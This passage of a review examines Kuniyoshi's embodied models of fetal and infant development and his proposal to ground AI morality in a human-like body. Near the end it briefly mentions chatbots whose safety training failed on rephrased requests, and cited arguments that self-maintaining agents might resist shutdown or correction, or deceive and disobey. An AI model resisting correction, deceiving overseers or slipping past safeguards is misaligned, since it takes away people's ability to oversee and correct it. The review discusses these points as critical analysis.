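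Earlier human evidence comes from preterm infants. In *Somatotopic Mapping of the Developing Sensorimotor Cortex in the Preterm Human Brain*, Dall'Orso, Steinweg and colleagues (2018) used robotic devices to stimulate 35 healthy infants in a scanner, the youngest just under 32 weeks after the start of the mother's last period. The review *MRI of the Neonatal Brain* concludes that a rough map of the body in the sensorimotor cortex is in place from 32 weeks, with different regions for the wrists, ankles and mouth.

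None of this rules out learning in the womb. A human fetus at 32 weeks has been moving for about 24 weeks, and macaques also move before birth. An early map of the body could come from genes, from those months of movement, or from movement refining a rough layout set by genes.

The fetal model cannot settle the matter either, because it starts at the age when real infants already have a rough map. Its designers also built in a layout by feeding signals from the leg, trunk, arm and head into the sensory cortex in that order, from the middle of the brain outwards. Learning affected only how these signals spread through the rest of the cortex and how well they stayed apart. The results fit the view that experience sharpens a body map, but they don't show that experience creates one. A harder test would be to scatter the inputs at random and check whether an ordered map still formed.

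### Touch that changes movement

In an earlier and simpler model, Mori and Kuniyoshi (2010) let learning affect the movements. They connected every touch sensor to the motor neurons and oscillators, and strengthened each connection when both ends were active together. Human fetuses first make more jerky limb movements and later touch their faces more often. The simulated fetus did both in the same order, and the order held when the experimenters varied the strength of the touch signals up to threefold.

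The experimenters then compared two skins, a human-like one with dense sensors on the face, hands and feet, and one with evenly spread sensors. The human-like skin produced significantly larger increases in both jerky movements and hand-to-face contact. A sensitive hand gives a strong signal when the arm moves, which strengthens the link from touch to muscle and makes the next movement more vigorous. The fetal posture keeps the hands near the face, so vigorous movements often end there.

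This is a cleaner test of embodiment than the comparison with the flat surface, because only the skin changed. Nothing in the model represents a face or makes touching it a goal. But a loop in which touch causes more movement will naturally favour contact between sensitive areas, and connecting every sensor to every motor neuron only roughly approximates a spinal cord. The experiment shows that the distribution of touch sensors can contribute to the order of development, though how much it contributes in a real fetus is unknown.

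### Measuring the movements of real infants

In *Open-ended movements structure sensorimotor information in early human development*, Kanazawa, Yamada and colleagues (2022) used motion capture to record the spontaneous movements of 12 newborns less than ten days old and 10 infants about three months old. Motion capture doesn't measure muscle activity or proprioception, so the researchers estimated both with a musculoskeletal model of an infant. They then looked for groups of signals that varied together and for the order in which these groups became active.

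The older infants showed more shared patterns and more sequences of movement than the newborns, who moved more randomly, according to Neuroscience News' *Spontaneous Baby Movements Are Important for Development of Coordinated Sensorimotor System*. Kanazawa calls the process "sensorimotor wandering", in which babies build up structure by drifting among patterns of movement and sensation without an evident goal. The newborns and older infants were different babies, so the study did not follow any one child's development. Brain growth could also produce the new patterns, in which case the wandering would be a result of that growth.

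The estimated sensations also depend on the simulated body. Researchers in Frankfurt and Prague joined the Tokyo group to examine this more broadly. In *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*, López, Kanazawa and colleagues (2026) replayed the movements from just under two minutes of video of a six-month-old on the child-sized robot iCub, the Frankfurt group's infant model MIMo, and EMFANT (the Embodied Model of Fetus and Infant), which Kuniyoshi's group developed after the 2016 model. The version of EMFANT they used had 162 muscle-tendon units and 5,000 touch sensors.

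MIMo reproduced the baby's posture most accurately, with an average error of 4.6 mm, while EMFANT gave the most detailed estimate of what the muscles sensed. The simulated sensations from each pair of bodies correlated at about 0.4, compared with less than 0.2 after the researchers shuffled the data in time. Some of the baby's experience is therefore captured whichever body is used, but the choice of body could still affect the result considerably. The simulated iCub, built to the proportions of a four-year-old, came closest to the self-touches that experts had coded by hand, so detailed anatomy evidently doesn't guarantee a better estimate of touch, although it helps with muscles.

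Kanazawa has since concluded that the body alone cannot explain development. One of his slides compares the real data with surrogate data, artificial signals that presumably keep the body's constraints but remove the baby's own pattern of activity. The surrogate data matched the structure in the real data well (correlations of 0.69 to 0.87) but did not predict how that structure changed with age (−0.30 to 0.02). The change was inversely related to experience, which Kanazawa tentatively interprets as curiosity about unfamiliar sensations.

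This qualification from Kuniyoshi's own group means that the body accounts for much of the structure present at a given age, but something else must account for how development proceeds from there.

### The self-prior and the origin of goals

The group's candidate for that missing element is the self-prior, a learned model of which combinations of sensations are familiar to an agent. When something unfamiliar appears, the agent acts to bring its sensations back towards the familiar ones. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) built the self-prior into active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions that should make its sensations match the ones it prefers. The designer usually fixes the preference, such as a battery level of 50%, but here the agent learns it from its own past experience.

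The simplest version has a left arm with three touch sensors and a right hand that can be in any of five positions. Two of the positions are off the arm. A sticker on the arm sets off the sensor beneath it continuously, but if the hand covers the sticker, the agent feels a single touch, as if there were no sticker. The agent knows exactly what each movement will lead to, so the cost of a future observation o reduces to

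G = −log C(o),

where C(o) is the share of past experience in which o occurred. The agent adds up the cost of each possible plan of four moves and chooses a plan with probability proportional to e^(−G).

Kim and colleagues first let the hand move at random for 10,000 steps without a sticker. Suppose it spent a fifth of the time in each position. Then "hand at 1, touch at 1" has a probability of 0.2, while "hand at 4, touch at 1", which never occurred, has a probability of perhaps 0.0001. If a sticker appears at position 1, each step a plan spends covering it makes the plan about 2,000 times more likely than a step spent at position 4 would. The simulated hand moved to the sticker, and followed it when the experimenters moved it to position 3.

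They then left the sticker at position 3 for another 20,000 random steps. By the same rough calculation, "hand at 4, touch at 3" then made up two thirds of a fifth of all experience, or 0.13, and the advantage of covering the sticker fell from 2,000 to about 1.5. As this suggests, the agent stopped reaching for a sticker at position 3, though it still reached for one at position 1. The same controller therefore produced different goals depending on the agent's experience.

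A second version used neural networks, a movable right arm and a left forearm with an 80 by 30 grid of touch sensors. After 2,000 training episodes, the hand reached for a sticker and stayed on it until the sticker came off. Kim and colleagues averaged the costs over 64 tests and found that they fell when the hand reached the sticker and were lowest once the sticker was gone.

The designers did not define any reward in terms of stickers or reaching, so they did not program the goal in the ordinary sense, but they did a good deal to bring it about. Half of the training episodes contained a sticker, which gave the network practice with stickers, but the designers selected the data for the self-prior so that only about 5% of episodes did. They also wrote the rule that ten steps of contact remove a sticker. In the simple version, covering the sticker is the only way to make the arm feel normal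 again. The reaching can fairly be called emergent only in a limited sense, because in this small world the training objective led almost directly to it.

The self-prior is also an awkward fit for the gap it is meant to fill, because Kanazawa's infant data suggest that babies are drawn to what is new, while the self-prior draws them to what is familiar. Active inference includes a separate term for gaining information, and a baby could well have both motives. Kim and colleagues leave the question of how such motives complement or conflict with each other to future work. Until that is studied, the self-prior explains why an infant might respond to a disturbance, but not why it would look for new things to do.

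Preterm infants who lie in a nest with soft boundaries keep their limbs bent and make fewer unstable stretching movements. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may be because the nest restores sensations the infants learned in the womb. But the boundary also physically restricts stretching. Comparing infants of the same age who had spent different lengths of time in the womb might help separate the two explanations.

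### What passing the mirror test shows

In 2026 the group applied the self-prior to the mirror mark test, using a simulated infant without a sense of touch. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for human infants, in which a mother secretly puts a spot of rouge beside her child's nose. The child passes by reaching for the spot after seeing it in the mirror. Psychologists have long treated this as the standard test of self-recognition.

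The self-prior offers a simple way to pass the mirror test. If an agent has often seen an unmarked face in the mirror, its self-prior assigns a low probability to a marked one. If the agent can also connect the image with its own movements, it can make the face familiar again by removing the mark. A pass in simulation therefore shows that the behaviour requires neither an instruction to remove marks nor an explicit concept of "me". It doesn't show that the agent is aware of itself, since correcting an unusual image could produce the same movement.

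In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) likewise suggest that an agent could partly pass the mirror test without being self-conscious. They also cite a critic's warning that a robot may simulate features of self-recognition without sharing the underlying mechanism. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, has passed too, reopening the argument about what the test measures in animals.

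An agent can also fail the mirror test even though it recognises itself. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (2022) describes a simulated agent that recognises itself but evaluates what it sees negatively and avoids the mirror. An observer who judged self-recognition by whether the agent touched a mark would wrongly conclude that it had not recognised itself.

A more revealing experiment would show the simulated infant a second, identical face that moves independently, and put the mark on that face. Lanillos and colleagues hold that an agent recognises its body by working out whether it is causing the effects it observes. An infant that reached for its own cheek whenever it saw a mark on any familiar face would fail by that standard, even if it always passed the ordinary test.

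Leaving out touch also matters, because real infants seem to use it. University of Texas at Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* reports that babies prompted to touch their own faces recognised themselves earlier than other babies. Neuroscience News' *Touch and See* adds that the study had two control groups and trained babies to reach for touch targets on the body. The study supports Kuniyoshi's general account better than a simulation without touch can. In his scenario, a fetus learns about itself from "double touch", when a hand and the skin it lands on both sense contact. An infant later learns about other people from touches that its own movements did not cause.

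The fetal and reaching models contain only one body, so they cannot test the second part of that scenario. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) adds an adult to MIMo. The adult's movements come from recordings of an actor holding a doll, and the software labels each contact as coming from the infant, the caregiver or the surroundings. The infant is still passive, so nearly all of its self-touch comes from the adult pressing its limbs together. Giving it Kuniyoshi's spinal oscillators would let researchers test whether an infant that moves by itself can learn to tell its own touches from someone else's.

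## His proposal to ground the values of AI in a body

Telling oneself apart from other people is also a step in Kuniyoshi's proposal for giving AI a moral sense. He presented it to Japan's education and science ministry in 2024, in the lecture slides that also describe his banana-peeling robot.

1. An AI system fitted to training data can fail on input outside that data, and nobody knows beforehand when it will.
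2. When it fails, it behaves in ways that no person would, which is dangerous and makes people reluctant to accept it.
3. Developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers in order to suppress improper replies. This controls only the output, so it also breaks down outside the training data.
4. These systems don't grasp meaning, including whether an outcome is good or bad.
5. A body constrains everything an agent does, even in situations it has never met. If the body is human-like, it also gives the agent and people a basis for understanding each other.

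Kuniyoshi concludes that AI of real benefit to people should develop both its intelligence and its moral sense from a human-like body.

His evidence about chatbots comes from cases in 2023 in which safety training blocked a harmful request in its ordinary form but failed when users put it in an unusual form. He also quotes Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and asks what "harm" would mean to a machine, which is the symbol grounding problem applied to a moral word. In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Kuniyoshi was already attributing the unreliability of AI to optimising systems on "large but limited data sets".

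### AI without a body in 2026

AI systems without bodies have since produced results that seem to count against his view. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. No training set contained the answer, so systems fitted to data can go beyond that data.

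Kuniyoshi's argument depends only on the weaker claim that such systems fail unpredictably. Mathematics is a lenient test for such failures because a checker can reject a hundred bad proofs and keep the good one, whereas a robot's mistake, such as dropping a patient, can't be discarded afterwards. His defenders could add that the models learned mathematics from text written by people with bodies, but if a system can gain the benefits of embodiment by reading, it may not need a body of its own.

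The claim about meaning is harder to test. If grasping a concept means using it correctly in new cases, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture is evidence that AI grasps some concepts very well. If it means having some experience of the thing through a body, current chatbots lack it by definition, and the claim no longer predicts any particular failure.

*Constructive Approach to the Emergence of Moral Sense*, the summary of Kuniyoshi's current project, begins from the premise that AI is "rapidly advancing beyond human-level intelligence". His case for embodiment now rests more on reliability and values than on what AI can achieve without a body.

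### Super-embodiment and the two routes to a moral sense

Kuniyoshi originally defined embodiment as lasting constraints on what an agent does and senses. This definition does little to explain values, because a constraint such as the fixed length of an upper arm does not determine what an agent wants. His 2024 article *From Embodiment to Super-Embodiment* names a broader concept. In a keynote lecture with almost the same title, Kuniyoshi (2025) extends the constraints to internal organs, metabolism, mental processes and interactions between agents. He expects this wider set to account for sensibilities, values and morals.

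Organs are a plausible source of values because they give an agent needs. For example, a lack of oxygen is bad for an animal even if no engineer has labelled it bad.

The current project turns this into a hypothesis with two routes. Kuniyoshi and colleagues have 174.72 million yen for it, from April 2025 to March 2028. In the first route, interoception, the sensing of the state of the organs, gives rise to emotion and preference, which lead to aesthetic and moral judgement. In the second, an agent learns to tell itself from others by moving and sensing its limbs, which leads to empathy and imitation and then to an understanding of other agents' actions and intentions. The moral sense depends on both routes. To object to bullying, for example, an agent has to recognise that one individual is hurting another, which it would learn through the second route, and be bothered by it, which would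 come from the first.

Kuniyoshi includes aesthetic judgement because brain-imaging studies found that beauty and goodness both activate the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that belongs to the emotional system and interacts with the internal organs. He adds in his slides that damaging or stimulating the inner part of this region can change moral and aesthetic judgements. The overlap is weak evidence for a special link between beauty and goodness, since the same region also responds to food and money. It may simply register how much a person values something.

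The team plans to test adults first, then infants, and finally robots. It ultimately aims to model all of development from the fetal stage onwards, but so far it has built only parts of the organ route.

### Breathing, heartbeat and alertness

The part of this work that deals most directly with the organs is a simulation of how shaking affects the body. *Respiratory entrainment of the locus coeruleus modulates arousal level* (Iwamoto, Yonekura and colleagues, 2023) models the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. It is the cortex's main source of norepinephrine, a chemical that helps regulate wakefulness and attention. In the model, it exchanges signals with the centres that control breathing and heartbeat. When undisturbed, the simulated person takes 16 breaths a minute and has a heart rate of 68, much like a healthy man at rest.

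The researchers then applied rhythmic input at 0.1 to 20 cycles per second. At 0.25 to 0.3 cycles per second, close to the normal pace of breathing, breathing synchronized with the input and arousal peaked. At around 10 cycles per second, arousal was low. These results agree with reports that slow swaying causes motion sickness and that faster vibration makes drivers drowsy, although some experiments have found the reverse.

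A run lasting a simulated hour suggested one reason for the conflict. With weak input at 0.25 cycles per second, the breathing rate was almost the same as the input rate, so the two slowly drifted in and out of step, and arousal rose and fell as they did. Iwamoto and colleagues think this may explain why the same motion can make a person feel sick at one time and sleepy at another.

In a follow-up, *Effects of external body vibrations on cognitive performance through brain–cardio–respiratory dynamics*, Iwamoto, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) added a model of the cortex and simulated what happens when each eye sees a different picture. People in this situation perceive first one picture and then the other. The researchers adjusted the model to match the breathing rates of volunteers who breathed slowly or quickly on purpose, or who pedalled an exercise bike. Both the model and the volunteers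 switched between the pictures more often when breathing was faster.

This comparison with human data supports the idea that the organs affect what the brain does. But in both models the shaking is an electric current fed directly into the locus coeruleus, so no simulated body moves. The models' output is arousal, or how alert someone is, which can be equally high in terror and delight. To ground a judgement of good or bad, an emotion must also be pleasant or unpleasant, and these models have no measure of that.

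### Preferences from internal balance

A separate model comes closer to preference. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal to keep two nutrients in balance. It lives in a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls. The ideal level of each nutrient, s_red and s_blue, is zero. In the standard version, each level falls by 0.00015 per time step, with 20 steps per second, and eating a ball raises the matching level by 0.1. The animal dies if either level goes below −1 or above 1. If it started at the ideal levels and ate nothing, it would starve in about five and a half minutes.

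In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides which events in the world earn a reward. Here the reward depends mainly on the animal's internal state:

R = 100 (dₜ − dₜ₊₁), with d = s_red² + s_blue².

The quantity d measures how far the body is from its ideal state, and the animal earns a reward whenever d falls. If s_blue is −0.3 and s_red is 0.1, d is 0.10. Eating a blue ball then reduces d to 0.05 and earns a reward of 5, while eating a red one raises d to 0.13 and earns a reward of −3. If the two levels were swapped, the rewards would be swapped too. The value of each ball therefore depends on the state of the body, as Kuniyoshi's organ route requires.

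The animal also received small penalties for tilting its trunk and for using force. Its controller was a neural network that had to learn to walk, find food and choose food at the same time, over as many as 150 million time steps, or nearly three months of simulated time.

To compare it with real animals, Yoshida and colleagues borrowed a test from nutritional biology. The experimenter offers only food with the wrong mix of nutrients, so that the animal must eat too much of one or too little of the other, and records the compromise it makes. The researchers tried three metabolisms:

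- When the body used the two nutrients independently, the animal's intake stayed as close as possible to the target overall.
- When a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, the animal overate one by about as much as it undershot the other.
- When the body disregarded one nutrient, the animal regulated only the other.

Biologists have seen all of these patterns in locusts. The reward formula was the same throughout, and only the metabolism differed. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues had earlier described this as outsourcing the reward's complexity to the body and its surroundings, in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021). The result is good support for Kuniyoshi's view that a body can organise behaviour without prescribing it, though the behaviour is not emergent in his strict sense, because the researchers trained it.

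In the same experiment, when the animal had the independent metabolism and its food was mostly red nutrient, it ate more red nutrient than the theory predicted. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that it had learned in training to look for blue balls when short of blue nutrient. In the test, it kept collecting blue balls even though they contained mostly red nutrient. The learned association had stopped working outside the training conditions, and Kuniyoshi criticizes AI without a body for this same failure.

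Kuniyoshi could fairly reply that the researchers had switched off learning for the test, and that an agent that kept developing might have noticed its red level rising and changed its habits. So a body can supply a signal that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's first response will be right, and in moral matters the first response may be the most important.

### What infants prefer

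Kuniyoshi turns to studies of babies for evidence about morality, because the vibration models and the foraging animal each involve only one individual. Kanakogi and colleagues (2017) showed six-month-olds animations in which one figure attacked another while a third either stepped in or did not. The infants preferred the figure that stepped in. In a second study (Kanakogi et al., 2022), eight-month-olds could look at a figure to make an object fall and crush it. After seeing one figure attack another, the infants looked more at the attacker. The researchers interpret this as punishment, and ran control experiments to rule out simpler reasons for looking.

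Kuniyoshi infers that the moral sense originates in sensorimotor learning, before anyone can teach it in words. The results make verbal instruction an unlikely source, but they don't distinguish learning through the body from an inborn tendency or from learning by watching how adults treat one another. Any of these could influence an infant by six months of age.

Infant studies of this kind have also proved hard to replicate. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that nearly all the infants they tested preferred a puppet-like figure that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed the climber down. Lucca and colleagues (2025) reported the results of ManyBabies 4, a replication by 37 laboratories that analysed 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of the infants who saw the social version, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

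This result counts against the claim that infants of that age reliably prefer helpers to hinderers in the hill scene. The study did not test whether infants prefer a defender to a bystander, or whether they punish attackers, so Kanakogi's findings stand for now. But Kuniyoshi's project aims to recreate the 2017 experiment in a model and then in a robot. It would be wise to repeat that experiment on a similar scale first, because the team could otherwise spend three years trying to reproduce an effect that doesn't exist.

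### Whether a shared body secures shared values

Kuniyoshi hopes for "a robust and loophole-free moral sense" that works beyond the training data. But a human body does not guarantee such a sense, since some people are cruel.

The gap in the reasoning shows up clearly in set notation. Let B be everything that an agent with a human-like body can do, and M everything that is morally acceptable. Kuniyoshi's premises imply that all the agent's behaviour lies within B. For there to be no loopholes, it must also lie within M, and having the body guarantees this only if

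B ⊆ M,

that is, if everything a human body permits is acceptable. Every assault is a counterexample. The length of the upper arm stays the same whether the hand offers a cup of tea or throws a punch. Indeed, constraints apply in every situation because they leave the content of behaviour open, and right and wrong are mostly a matter of content.

Super-embodiment is meant to close this gap by adding feelings. An agent that found cruelty sickening would have a reason to avoid it, and most people seem to work that way. But this is a tendency, which anger, fear or a persuasive ideology can override. A more modest version of the claim still holds. If an AI went wrong in human ways, people might see it coming, as they often do with one another, and that would answer Kuniyoshi's worry about behaviour that no person would produce. This foresight would be less reassuring if the system could act much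 faster than people can respond.

Unlike an arm, whose length is a physical fact, a simulated organ consists of numbers that somebody can edit. Yoshida and colleagues deliberately changed such numbers. They raised the weight on one nutrient from equal to 16 times that of the other, and the animal gradually stopped caring about balance. An AI's bodily values would last only as long as those numbers were protected.

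Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make a related case in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* without relying on Kuniyoshi's models. Their work is partly connected to his through co-author Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist whose work on emotion and reason Kuniyoshi cites. They argue that an agent must be part of the world it acts on and break down permanently unless it maintains itself, but it doesn't need a human shape. Such an agent should try to keep its future options open, which they call empowerment. It has a reason to protect other agents because they can widen those options. It should also be wary of irreversible actions.

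This reason for care is a conditional one. An agent that looks after people because they are useful to it has less reason to do so once it can manage alone. Christov-Moore and colleagues also report a finding that weakens the link between having a body and caring about others. In simulations where two agents each had to keep their own bodies in balance, an agent that could merely observe its partner's condition did not help. Helping appeared only when the partner's imbalance counted towards the agent's own drive. In simplified form, the agent has to reduce

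D = d_self + w · d_partner,

and it helps only if w is greater than zero. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) describes a set-up of this kind, modelled on an experiment about altruism in monkeys. In these simulations the designer supplies w. Kuniyoshi could count such coupling as part of super-embodiment, which includes interactions between agents, but he would then need to show how development produces it without a designer writing it in.

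Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to stay alive might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous. That is possible, but they offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent, and an engineer can avoid the first danger by leaving out the drive to stay alive.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025), an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, also starts from biology but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Kuniyoshi's. Minai argues that the autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning that make an agent useful in an unpredictable world also enable it to deceive and disobey, so complete alignment with human wishes is impossible in principle. Minai says people should expect, at most, behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, which is about what they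 expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

Minai's argument for impossibility is hasty, because an agent can be able to do harm without being disposed to do it. His point about learning is a bigger problem for Kuniyoshi. Minai warns that an agent that learns throughout its life could lose any "factory settings" for good behaviour, whether gradually or by choice. Kuniyoshi wants an agent that never stops developing, so he needs the values it forms early to survive everything it learns later. A direct test would be to raise a simulated infant until it prefers the defender to the bystander, then let it keep learning in a world that rewards bullying, and see whether the preference lasts.
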